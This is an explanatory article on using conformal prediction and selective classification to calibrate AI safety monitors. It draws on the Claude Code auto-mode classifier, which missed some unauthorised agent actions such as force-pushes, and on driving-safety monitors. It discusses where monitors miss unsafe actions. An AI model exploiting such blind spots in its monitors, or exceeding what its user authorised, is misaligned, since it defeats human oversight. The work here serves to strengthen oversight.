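# Conformal prediction, abstention and set-valued outputs in the oversight of AI systems

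## What is a prediction set, and how is its guarantee obtained?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for measuring the uncertainty of a model's predictions. It returns a prediction set instead of a single answer. The set contains every answer that the model's record on earlier cases does not rule out. The user chooses an error rate in advance, say 10%, and the method builds the sets so that on average at least 90% of them contain the correct answer. The method assumes nothing about how the model works or how accurate it is. A related family of methods, selective classification, lets a model decline to answer when its confidence is low. *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998) described the earliest form of conformal prediction, which attached a degree of confidence to the two-label predictions of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups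 of examples with a boundary. The book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, 2005) set out the full theory.

In the oversight of AI systems, the predictive model usually checks another model. A monitor scores how unsafe an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions look. A safety classifier is a monitor trained to label a single text or action as safe or unsafe. A reward model is trained on human preferences to score how good an answer is. An AI judge is a language model that rates an answer or picks the better of two. Each usually gives the overseer (the person, team or system that decides what to do with the output) a single verdict or score.

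### What a single verdict leaves out

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a monitor of this kind. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, then emits a single token, "yes" to block the next action or "no" to let it run. After a "yes", the classifier rereads the same transcript, reasons in writing, and gives the final verdict. On 10,000 real commands from Anthropic staff, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, they let 17% through.

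In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a force-push that overwrites shared code history, but was wrong about whether the user had consented to it. For instance, a user had said to clean up a pull request, and it was unclear whether that covered a force-push. A careful human reviewer might have said "I can't tell, ask the user." The classifier could only block or allow, so the overseer received the same "allow" as for a routine web request.

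This monitor performs well compared with human review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one planted dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. But a verdict alone doesn't help an overseer find the 11% that the classifier missed.

*ProbGuard* (2026), a proposal for a probabilistic safety filter, objects that existing filters map a text to one discrete label even though its safety is uncertain, especially while a model is still writing it. Because a language model assigns a probability to every token it might emit, the label has a probability that could be shown to the overseer, but this probability is often wrong. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a classifier to predict a single verdict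 token teaches it to rely on shortcuts and makes it overconfident. For Qwen3Guard, a widely used safety classifier, the paper reports an expected calibration error of 0.1384, meaning that its stated confidence and its actual accuracy differed by about 14 percentage points on average. The paper also gives an example in which moving the phrase "credit card details" within a prompt can reverse a classifier's decision.

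Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, measured what happens when an overseer treats such probabilities as accurate. They showed two vision-language models a camera view from a simulated car, with the planned path drawn on it, and asked whether the path was safe. When the models had to pick one label, one flagged 4.6% of the paths that ended in a collision and the other flagged 39.1%. A looser rule, with cut-offs at 0.1 and 0.9, also allowed the answer "both". This rule would have been the natural choice if the probabilities had been accurate, but with it the models flagged 20.1% and 78.1% of those paths, against a target of 90%.

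Conformal prediction sets the cut-off using the model's record on cases whose answers are known, because the probability is informative but its scale alone cannot supply a cut-off.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which calibrates on cases separate from those used for training. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes the procedure for a classifier.

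1. Fix the model. For a monitor built on a language model this includes the prompt. Nothing about it may change afterwards.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is larger the worse a label fits a case. The usual choice is s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to label y for case x. If the monitor gives an action a 0.94 probability of being safe, the label "safe" has a score of 0.06 and the label "unsafe" a score of 0.94.
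3. Take a calibration set: n cases with known labels that played no part in training. For each one, compute the score of its true label. Call these scores S₁, …, Sₙ.
4. Choose the error rate α. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold, q.
5. For a new case, compute the score of every possible label and return all the labels whose score is at or below q.

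If k is larger than n, the calibration set is too small for the error rate, so the threshold becomes infinite and every prediction set contains every label. This happens whenever α is below 1/(n+1). An error rate of 10% requires at least 9 calibration cases, 1% requires 99, and 0.1% requires 999.

The calibration cases have to be ones the model was not trained on, because a model usually fits its training data better than new data. Scores on training cases would be too low, which would make the threshold too low, and the sets would miss the true label too often.

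Suppose, to take invented numbers, that engineers have labelled 19 actions of an agent as safe or unsafe, and that the monitor's scores for the true labels, in order, are

0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33, 0.41, 0.48, 0.56, 0.64, 0.91.

Three of the 19 scores exceed 0.5, so a forced verdict would have been wrong on those three actions. With α = 0.10, the rank is 20 × 0.90 = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 0.64. A label stays in the set if its score is at most 0.64, which means the monitor gives it a probability of at least 0.36.

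Suppose the monitor gives a new action a 0.94 probability of being safe and 0.06 of being unsafe. The score for "safe" is 0.06, which is below the threshold of 0.64, and the score for "unsafe" is 0.94, which is above it, so the prediction set is {safe}. For a second action, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, and the scores are 0.40 and 0.60. Both scores are below the threshold, so the prediction set is {safe, unsafe}. If the monitor were limited to one label per action, it would output "safe" for both.

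Calibration changes the threshold for including a label in the prediction set, but it can't add uncertainty that is missing from the monitor's scores. If the monitor gives "safe" a probability of 0.99 when the user's consent is unclear, as may well have happened in some of Anthropic's misses, the set will still be {safe}.

### Why the sets contain the true label often enough

The proof uses S, the score of the new case's true label, which nobody knows yet. By step 5, the prediction set contains the true label exactly when S ≤ q, where q is the kth smallest of the n calibration scores. The probability that the set contains the true label is therefore the probability that S ≤ q.

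Put all n+1 scores in one line, from smallest to largest, and assume for the moment that no two are equal. If the new case is of the same kind as the calibration cases, S is equally likely to stand at any of the n+1 places. It is no larger than the kth smallest calibration score exactly when it stands at one of the first k places. Hence

P(true label in the set) = k/(n+1) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1) ≥ 1 − α.

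This probability is the coverage of the sets. In the example it is 18/20, or exactly 90%. If there are no ties, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1), because rounding up adds less than one to the rank. This limits how far coverage can exceed the target of 1 − α.

The rank includes a "+1" because the new case is ranked along with the calibration cases. With ten calibration cases and a 90% target, the formula gives the 10th smallest score, which covers the new score with probability 10/11, about 91%. The 9th smallest covers 90% of the calibration scores, but it would cover the new score with probability only 9/11, about 82%.

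Tied scores can push coverage well above the target, though the lower bound still holds. Ties are common when an AI judge grades on a scale of one to ten. In an extreme case, a monitor gives both labels a probability of 0.5 every time. All its scores and the threshold are then 0.5, so every set contains both labels. Coverage is 100%, but the monitor is worthless because its sets never help distinguish one label from the other.

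The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the model, so a poor model also reaches 90% coverage, but with larger sets that are less useful to the overseer. Marques and colleagues first calibrated the probabilities that their two driving models gave to the words "safe" and "unsafe". The resulting sets contained "unsafe" for more than 99% of the paths that led to a collision, but also for 95.6% and 99.0% of the harmless ones. They got better results by fitting a small classifier to the models' internal activations and using its probability in the same formula, 1 − p. The sets then flagged 89.6% and 88.4% of the colliding paths, though false alarms remained frequent, at 51.8% and 44.5% of the safe paths. Angelopoulos and Bates make the same point in their tutorial: the guarantee always holds, but the usefulness of the sets depends on the score function.

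### Where exchangeability enters

The proof makes one assumption about the world, that S is equally likely to stand at each place in the line, and the rest is counting. This assumption follows from exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines random quantities Z₁, …, Zₘ as exchangeable if shuffling them in any way leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable and the score function is fixed, the scores are exchangeable too, so S is equally likely to stand at each place.

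Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. An engineer with a log of 10,000 agent actions can therefore label a random 1,000 of them, calibrate on those, and have the guarantee for each of the other 9,000, however unusual the log is. The guarantee extends to next month's log only if next month's actions are exchangeable with this month's, and new users, new attacks or a new version of the agent can make them not exchangeable.

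The guarantee can also fail less visibly, because the model may depend on the calibration data without having been trained on them. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of an engineer who computes the error of two models on the calibration set and keeps the better one. The 90% guarantee no longer holds, because the chosen model's calibration scores are now slightly too favourable. Choosing between two prompts for a monitor in this way would cause the same problem. Cases may also depend on each other. Frames from one drive look alike, as do successive commands in one coding session, so a random split would put near-copies on both sides. Marques and colleagues kept all the frames of a driving scenario on the same side of their split, so that the test scenarios were new to the monitor. They concede that exchangeability might not hold in their experiments, and they checked the coverage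 empirically.

### The same set from p-values

There is another way to arrive at the set, which gives the overseer more information. For each possible label y of the new case x, count the calibration scores that are at least as large as s(x, y), and compute

p(y) = (1 + number of i with Sᵢ ≥ s(x, y)) / (n+1).

This is the conformal p-value of the label y. It is used to test the hypothesis that the new case, with label y attached, is exchangeable with the calibration cases. A small value means that few calibration cases fit their true labels as badly as the new case fits y.

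The prediction set consists of exactly the labels with p(y) > α. Suppose that p(y) ≤ α. Then at most α(n+1) − 1 calibration scores are greater than or equal to s(x, y), so at least (1−α)(n+1) are smaller. The number of smaller scores is a whole number, so it is at least k. The kth smallest score, q, is therefore smaller than s(x, y), and step 5 leaves y out. Each step also works in reverse, so any label that step 5 leaves out has p(y) ≤ α.

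In the example, 14 of the 19 calibration scores are at least 0.06, so the label "safe" for the first action has a p-value of 15/20 = 0.75. No calibration score reaches 0.94, so "unsafe" has a p-value of 1/20 = 0.05. For the second action, the p-values are 6/20 = 0.30 for "safe" and 3/20 = 0.15 for "unsafe". At α = 0.10, the prediction sets are {safe} for the first action and {safe, unsafe} for the second, as before.

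The overseer can also see from the p-values how close each call was. An error rate of 15% would have removed "unsafe" from the second set, and at any rate under 5% the first action's set would have contained both labels. A p-value of 0.05 for "unsafe" does not mean that the action has a 5% chance of being unsafe, and the p-values for the different labels need not add up to one. The guarantee is for an α chosen before seeing the p-values, so the overseer may not look at them first and then pick the α that gives a convenient set.

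### What the 90% is an average of

The rank argument proves a property called marginal coverage. The probability in this guarantee is taken over the draws of both the new case and the calibration set. An overseer who sees {safe} next to a particular action therefore cannot conclude from the proof that this action is safe with 90% probability.

Prediction sets can have high average coverage yet always fail for one group. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Sets that always contain the truth for group A and never for group B have 90% coverage. For a monitor, the worrying group is unsafe actions. If these make up 2% of the traffic, sets that never contain the label "unsafe" can still reach 98% coverage, which is a reason to calibrate separately for each true label. Coverage of at least 90% for every individual input would be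 even better, but no method can usefully guarantee it without further assumptions about the data.

The 90% guarantee is an average over calibration sets, but a deployed monitor has only one. Once its threshold q is set, its prediction sets will contain the true label in a fixed share of future cases, which may be above or below 90%. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) derives how this share, the long-run coverage, varies between calibration sets, and traces the result to tolerance regions, which statisticians had studied since the 1940s. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution (exchangeability is not enough) and there are no ties, the long-run coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. The coverage is the share of all future scores at or below q, and it depends only on the order of the scores, so we can treat them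 as uniform between 0 and 1. The coverage is then the kth smallest of n uniform numbers, which has this Beta distribution.

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.10, coverage will typically lie between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes. The standard deviation of the coverage is approximately the square root of α(1−α)/(n+2), or 0.9 percentage points for 1,000 cases, 3 points for 100, and 6.5 points for the 19 in the example. Those 19 cases are too few, because they leave a 42% chance that the monitor's long-run coverage is below 90% and about an 8% chance that it is below 80%.

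An overseer who wants assurance about the one calibration set in hand can use a stricter threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to choose the threshold's rank among the calibration scores so that, with a stated confidence, long-run coverage is at least 1 − α. For 95% confidence in 90% coverage with 1,000 cases, the threshold is roughly the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st, which makes the prediction sets modestly larger. With 19 cases, no finite threshold is strict enough, because even the largest score leaves a 13.5% chance that coverage falls below 90%.

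## What does it mean when a monitor answers safe, unsafe, both or neither?

A monitor with the labels "safe" and "unsafe" can return four prediction sets. An overseer can act on a singleton, {safe} or {unsafe}. The ambiguous set {safe, unsafe} is never wrong, because it contains every possible label, but it therefore doesn't help the overseer choose between them. The empty set always counts as an error, since every action is either safe or unsafe.

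### Two thresholds on one score

Let u be the probability that the monitor gives to "unsafe". With the score 1 − p(y | x), the nonconformity score is u for "safe" and 1 − u for "unsafe". A threshold q therefore keeps "safe" when u ≤ q and "unsafe" when u ≥ 1 − q. If q is 0.5 or more, these two ranges overlap, and actions in the overlap get both labels. If q is below 0.5, actions in the gap between the ranges get neither.

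In the example with 19 calibration actions, a tolerated error rate of 10% gave a threshold of 0.64. The second action had u = 0.40, between the cut-offs of 0.36 and 0.64, so its set was {safe, unsafe}. At an error rate of 20%, the threshold is the 16th smallest score, 0.48, and the same action gets {safe}. At 30%, the threshold is the 14th smallest score, 0.33, and the action gets the empty set because 0.40 lies between 0.33 and 0.67. The monitor's probability for the action is the same in all three cases.

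The two labels may also have separate thresholds, q_safe and q_unsafe. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) proves that even then, a single pair of thresholds can't produce ambiguous sets for some actions and empty sets for others. An action gets both labels only if u ≤ q_safe and 1 − u ≤ q_unsafe, so q_safe + q_unsafe ≥ 1. An action gets neither label only if u > q_safe and 1 − u > q_unsafe, so q_safe + q_unsafe < 1.

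Published results sometimes include both ambiguous sets, which contain both labels, and empty sets, which contain neither, because they pool several monitors. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, calibrated 14 automatic checks of passport photographs, such as "eyes open" and "no sunglasses". Each check had its own thresholds, so some could produce ambiguous sets while others produced empty ones.

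### When "neither" can signal novelty

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, treat ambiguous and empty sets as two ways of declining to answer. They call an ambiguous set an ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot separate the labels because the classes overlap or the training labels were unreliable. They call an empty set a novelty rejection, where no label fits the case well because it is rare or unlike the training data. The difference would matter to an overseer, since an ambiguous action may need a closer look at what the user wanted, while a new kind of action may mean the monitor is out of date.

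With the usual score, however, an empty set does not mean the input is novel. The action with u = 0.40 got "neither" at a 30% error rate only because its probability was close to even. Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018) point out in *Cautious Deep Learning* that with any score based on p(y | x), the cases most likely to get an empty set are those with evenly split probabilities, for which the sensible answer is "both". Sadinle and colleagues also found truly ambiguous cases among their empty sets. They attribute empty sets mostly to a tolerated error rate that is high given how well the model separates the classes. With two labels, an engineer can replace each empty set with the more probable label without reducing coverage.

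Bayes' rule explains why p(y | x) cannot reveal novelty:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x).

Dividing by p(x) removes the information about how unusual the case is. The probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" must add up to one even for an action unlike anything in the training data, so one of them may well be close to one. *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Tibshirani, 2019) illustrates this with a logistic regression that separated two groups of points almost perfectly. When applied to points far from both groups, it assigned most of them to one group with high confidence. A monitor that did the same with a new kind of attack would return {safe} or {unsafe}.

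A monitor can signal novelty only if its score is based on p(x | y), which measures separately how typical an action is of safe actions and of unsafe ones. Hechtlinger and colleagues estimate this density for each label and set a threshold that a share 1 − α of the label's calibration cases reach. They include the label in the output if the new action's density is above that threshold. An unfamiliar action has a low density under both labels, so the output is the empty set, or "neither". The two densities need not add up to one, so the same monitor can return "both" for other actions.

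Density scores give up some accuracy because they ignore what distinguishes one label from the other. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, choosing the category with the highest density was right 72.1% of the time, against 79% for the neural network that supplied the features. Guan and Tibshirani construct an example with ten features, where the first alone separates two classes well. The density sets still contained both classes for a large share of the points, because the other nine features carried as much weight as the first. Their remedy, BCOPS, trains one classifier per label to tell that label's known cases from a batch of unlabelled new ones, and uses the classifier's output as the score. For a monitor, the new cases could come from the deployment log. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) measures this method's performance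 partly by the share of outliers that receive an empty set.

A simpler arrangement keeps the usual score for the verdict and adds a separate novelty test. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a conformal version that flags at most a share α of ordinary cases as outliers. The share of new cases it flags has no such guarantee and depends on how good the outlier score is. If new kinds of action are rare, most flags will be false. Suppose 50 of 10,000 actions are of a new kind and the test flags 5% of the ordinary ones. It then raises about 500 false flags and at most 50 correct ones.

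### The error rate among singletons

An overseer who acts only on singletons needs to know how often they are wrong. The coverage guarantee does not give this number, because coverage is an average over sets of every size. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) makes the same point, and describes a system of debating language models that acts on singletons and escalates ambiguous sets to a human.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive the singleton error rate from the fact that the three sizes of set exhaust the possibilities. Write ε for the probability that a set misses the true label (the α of the earlier formulas). Then

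ε = P(error | empty) P(empty) + P(error | singleton) P(singleton) + P(error | both) P(both).

An empty set is always an error and an ambiguous set never is, so the first conditional probability is 1 and the last is 0. Rearranging gives

P(error | singleton) = (ε − P(empty)) / P(singleton).

Suppose ε = 5%, and a monitor returns empty sets for 1% of actions and singletons for 40%. In 10,000 actions there are 500 errors. The 5,900 sets containing both labels are never wrong and the 100 empty sets always are, so the other 400 errors are among the 4,000 singletons that the overseer acts on. The error rate among singletons is therefore (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.40 = 10%, twice the rate that the overseer chose. At a given ε, the more often a monitor answers "both", the higher the error rate among its remaining sets.

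The overseer can estimate this rate without labels. After n predictions with e empty sets and s singletons, the estimate is (nε − e) / s. It is noisy when there are few singletons.

The formula is exact when errors occur with probability exactly ε, as they do in an online procedure that receives the true label after each prediction, adds the case to its record and breaks ties at random. If engineers calibrate a monitor only once, offline, the guarantee is weaker because errors are no longer independent and the long-run error rate may be above ε. A small excess greatly raises the error rate among singletons. If the true rate in the example were 7% instead of 5%, with the same shares of empty sets and singletons, 15% of the singleton verdicts would be wrong.

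Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues handle this by running the monitor at a stricter error rate,

ε̃ = ε − √(ln(1/δ) / (2h)),

where h is the number of calibration cases and δ is the accepted chance of an unlucky calibration set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is then at most ε, and the singleton error rate is at most (ε − P(empty)) / P(singleton), using the shares of sets that the stricter monitor produces. (The paper prints ε̃ in this numerator, but its own derivation gives ε, and ε̃ would make the bound too low.) For ε = 5%, δ = 5% and 1,000 calibration cases, ε̃ is only 1.1%, and with fewer than about 600 cases it is not even positive. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, uses the exact Beta distribution of long-run coverage instead. With the same 1,000 cases, that calculation allows an error rate of about 3.9%, so the monitor returns fewer ambiguous sets for the same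 assurance.

### When harm is rare

A monitor can have high average coverage and a low singleton error rate and still miss every unsafe action. If 1% of an agent's actions are unsafe, a monitor that always answers {safe} has 99% coverage. Its singleton error rate is only 1%, because every answer is a singleton and 1% of them are wrong.

Calibration with a single threshold doesn't rule this out. Almost all the calibration scores come from safe actions, so they determine the threshold. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) cites an earlier comparison on imbalanced data in which standard calibration tended to cover the common class too often and the rare class too seldom. In Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova's passport checks, a single threshold per check gave about 90% coverage overall. But in the check for posterization, where smooth shading breaks into bands, the sets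 contained "violation" for only 37% of the photographs that had the fault.

The remedy is to calibrate each label on its own cases. Statisticians call this class-conditional calibration, or Mondrian conformal prediction when the groups may be of any kind. For each label y, take the n_y calibration cases whose true label is y, and set

q_y = the score at rank ⌈(n_y + 1)(1 − α_y)⌉ among those n_y scores,

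C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q_y}.

The true label of a new action is unknown, so the monitor tests each candidate label against the cases that have that label, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain. A truly unsafe action is exchangeable with the unsafe calibration cases, so the earlier rank argument applies within that group and gives

P(y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α_y for each label y.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (2026) applies the same construction to imbalanced data from several domains. In the passport study, the construction raised coverage of the posterization fault from 37% to 89%, and the averages for all 14 checks were between 89% and 92%.

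Now take 10,000 actions, of which 100 are unsafe, and a target of 90% for each label. On average, at least 90 of the unsafe actions will have "unsafe" in their set, and at least 8,910 of the 9,900 safe actions will have "safe" in theirs. The remaining numbers depend on the monitor. With an invented monitor that exactly meets both targets, they might be:

| Prediction set | Safe actions | Unsafe actions | Total |
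|---|---|---|---|
| {safe} | 7,920 | 10 | 7,930 |
| {safe, unsafe} | 990 | 20 | 1,010 |
| {unsafe} | 990 | 70 | 1,060 |
| empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This monitor's overall coverage is 90%, lower than that of the monitor that always answers {safe}, but it lets only 10 unsafe actions through as {safe}. Class-conditional calibration limits that number because an unsafe action gets a set that omits "unsafe", either {safe} or the empty set, with probability at most α_unsafe. It does not guarantee that 90% of unsafe actions get {unsafe}. Only 70 do here, and an overseer who ignored ambiguous sets would miss another 20.

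An overseer who sees a verdict needs the error rate for that row of the table, but the guarantee applies to the columns. A {safe} verdict is wrong in 10 of 7,930 cases, or 0.13%. An {unsafe} verdict is wrong in 990 of 1,060 cases, or 93%, because safe actions are much more common than unsafe ones. The singleton formula gives a combined error rate of 0.10 / 0.899 = 11.1%, which is far from the rate for either verdict.

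The overseer also can't work out a singleton error rate for unsafe actions from an unlabelled log, because the log doesn't show which empty sets and singletons belong to unsafe actions. Zwart proposes labelling a second random sample after the thresholds are final and counting the cases in each cell of such a table. The calibration cases can't be used for this count because they determined the thresholds.

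The two labels can have different error rates. If the overseer lowers α_safe from 10% to 1%, the number of safe actions that get {unsafe} falls from 990 to 99, and the other 891 move to the ambiguous set. The monitor still misses the same 10 unsafe actions, and the same 1,980 safe actions still have "unsafe" in their set, because both numbers depend only on the threshold for "unsafe".

### The price of separate thresholds

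Better coverage of unsafe cases usually means more ambiguous sets. Marques and colleagues compared their full driving monitor, which uses a separate threshold for each label, with a version that used one final threshold for both. With one of their two vision-language models, separate thresholds raised the share of colliding paths that the monitor flagged from 70.9% to 89.6%. They also raised ambiguous sets from 6.1% to 37.6% of all frames, and false alarms from 15.4% to 51.8% of safe frames.

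The share of ambiguous sets rose much less in the passport study, from 1% to 4%, because the underlying classifiers separated most cases well. When Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova removed the most informative inputs, coverage of violations stayed above 90%, but 55% of the sets contained both labels. However, *CHOIR* (2026), a study of injury severity in car crashes, notes that separate calibration can raise or lower the average set size, because it enlarges the sets for hard classes and shrinks them for easy ones.

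Setting a separate threshold for each class doesn't make a monitor more accurate either. In the passport study, the monitor wrongly rejected 2.7% of compliant cases and abstained on 9.6% of all cases when it used an ordinary confidence cut-off tuned on the calibration data. With class-conditional calibration, it wrongly rejected 3.9% and abstained on 10.4%. But class-conditional calibration lets the overseer choose the coverage of violations in advance.

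That choice requires labelled unsafe cases. The minimum of 9 calibration cases for a 10% error rate, or 99 for 1%, applies to unsafe cases alone. If 1% of actions are unsafe, a random sample must contain about 9,900 actions to include 99 unsafe ones. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026) notes that small groups also make long-run coverage less predictable. The passport check for a frontal pose had about 12 violations for calibration, and its measured coverage ranged from 60% to 100% across ten random splits of the data, although the small number of test violations added to that spread.

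With too few labelled unsafe cases, the threshold for "unsafe" becomes infinite, and the label appears in every set. This happened when Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova tried to make all 14 sets for a photograph correct at once with 90% probability. Their correction required 99.3% coverage from each check, which takes at least 139 labelled violations per check. The check with the most violations had a median of 114, so "violation" stayed in nearly every set, and the system requested a new photograph every time.

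## Which error rates can be guaranteed when a classifier may abstain?

A monitor that returns {safe, unsafe} has in effect declined to answer. With conformal prediction, the overseer chooses the coverage, which is how often the sets include the true label, but can't choose the error rate among sets that contain a single label. Selective classification instead lets the overseer choose the error rate among the cases the classifier answers.

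A selective classifier consists of a classifier h, which picks a label for each case x, and a confidence score g(x), usually the probability of the most probable label. It answers h(x) if g(x) ≥ τ and abstains otherwise. Two rates describe how it performs at a threshold τ:

acceptance rate = P(g(X) ≥ τ)

selective error = P(h(X) ≠ Y | g(X) ≥ τ).

Plotting one rate against the other for every τ gives the trade-off curve. For example, the invented monitor with 19 labelled actions gave wrong forced verdicts on three of them, with confidence 0.56, 0.64 and 0.91.

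| Minimum confidence | Actions answered | Wrong answers | Acceptance rate | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 19 | 3 | 100% | 15.8% |
| 0.65 | 15 | 1 | 79% | 6.7% |
| 0.80 | 12 | 1 | 63% | 8.3% |
| 0.91 | 8 | 1 | 42% | 12.5% |
| 0.92 | 7 | 0 | 37% | 0% |

In selective classification, "coverage" means the acceptance rate, so a model with 90% coverage answers 90% of cases, rightly or wrongly. In conformal prediction, 90% coverage means that 90% of the sets contain the true label. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) uses the word in both senses.

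### Chow's rule

In a 1957 paper on machines that read printed characters, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should abstain. Chow analysed the resulting trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1970. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) states the rule using a penalty of 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed amount c for abstaining.

Suppose the most probable label for a case has probability p. Answering with that label costs 1 − p on average, and abstaining costs c. The classifier should therefore answer when 1 − p ≤ c, which means when

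p ≥ 1 − c.

If the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. With two labels, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the classifier should never abstain if the penalty for abstaining is more than half the penalty for an error.

The same reasoning works when missing an unsafe action is worse than raising a false alarm. Let u be the probability that an action is unsafe, m the loss from a miss, f the loss from a false alarm and c the loss from abstaining. The expected loss is um for allowing the action and (1 − u)f for blocking it. When c/m + c/f < 1, the monitor should allow the action if u ≤ c/m, block it if u ≥ 1 − c/f, and abstain in between. If the loss is 1 for abstaining, 4 for a false alarm and 200 for a miss, the monitor allows actions up to u = 0.005 and blocks them from u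 = 0.75.

Chow's rule is optimal only if these probabilities are correct, and safety classifiers' probabilities often aren't. Even with correct probabilities, the rule minimises a cost and doesn't keep any particular error rate below a target. To do that, engineers have to set the threshold using labelled cases.

### Bounding the error on average

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends split conformal prediction to other kinds of error. The engineer defines a loss between 0 and 1 for each case, and a setting λ that makes the system more cautious when raised. Raising λ must never increase the loss on any case. To control missed detections, for example, the engineer calibrates on unsafe cases only. The loss is 1 if the monitor misses the case and 0 if it flags it, and raising λ lowers the cut-off for flagging.

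Let R̂(λ) be the average loss on n calibration cases, and ε the error rate that the overseer will tolerate. The method picks the least cautious λ for which

n/(n+1) × R̂(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ ε.

If no λ satisfies this, the method picks the most cautious one, which for a monitor means flagging everything.

The proof resembles the one for coverage. The loss on the new case is at most 1, so the left side of the inequality is at least the average loss over all n + 1 cases. The chosen λ therefore keeps that average at or below ε. The least cautious setting that does so, λ′, depends on the n + 1 cases but not on their order. The new case is therefore equally likely to be any one of them, and its expected loss at λ′ is at most ε. The chosen λ is at least as cautious as λ′, and more caution never raises a loss, so the expected loss at the chosen λ is also at most ε.

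Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that marks tumours in images of the gut. They calibrated it on 1,000 images so that it would miss 10% of the tumour pixels on average. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

For missed detections, the rule depends only on how many unsafe calibration cases the monitor misses. If it misses k of n, the condition is (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε. With 999 unsafe cases and a 1% target, the monitor may miss up to nine. Even with no misses, n must be at least 1/ε − 1, the same minimum as for class-conditional prediction sets.

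### How many unsafe examples a bound needs

Like marginal coverage, this guarantee is an average over calibration sets, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note in their textbook. With 99 unsafe calibration cases and a 1% target, the monitor may not miss any of them, so the cut-off must equal their lowest score. If the cases are independent draws with no tied scores, the chance that more than a share r of future unsafe cases fall below that cut-off is (1 − r)^99. The monitor's true missed-detection rate therefore has a 37% chance of exceeding 1% and about a 5% chance of exceeding 3%.

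Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, aim for a stronger guarantee, that the true error rate of the deployed system is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. One way to obtain it is to compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate and to deploy only a threshold whose bound is below ε. When the calibration cases contain k errors, the bound is the highest error rate at which k or fewer errors would still have a probability of δ. With no errors the condition is simply

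(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

| Target missed-detection rate | Unsafe cases needed, on average | Unsafe cases needed, with 95% confidence and no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Allowing any misses raises the number of unsafe cases needed. For a 1% target with 95% confidence, allowing one miss requires 473 unsafe cases, and allowing two requires 628. Real test sets are often far smaller. The Claude Code classifier missed nine of 52 unauthorised actions. Even if those 52 were independent draws from the unauthorised actions it will encounter, this result would show with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below about 28%.

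If one action in 1,000 is unsafe, an overseer would have to label about 299,000 randomly sampled actions to find 299 unsafe ones. Bounding missed unsafe actions as a share of all actions might avoid this labelling, but a monitor that flags nothing could meet such a bound, just as one that always answers {safe} can have high coverage.

If nobody has observed the harm, n is zero. The average guarantee then requires 1 ≤ ε, and the upper confidence bound on the missed-detection rate is 100%, so the only monitor with a guarantee is one that flags everything. If reviewers check 300,000 random actions and find no case of the harm, they can still be 95% confident that it occurs in at most about one action in 100,000. This limits how common the harm is under present conditions, but not how often the monitor would miss it. Engineers can also calibrate on staged examples, but the guarantee then extends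 to real cases only if they are exchangeable with the staged ones.

### When a higher threshold raises the error

Selective error is harder to control than missed detections because raising the threshold changes which cases it is computed over. In the table for the 19 actions, selective error rises from 6.7% to 12.5% as the minimum confidence goes from 0.65 to 0.91, because the higher threshold excludes correct answers but keeps the remaining wrong answer, which has a confidence of 0.91.

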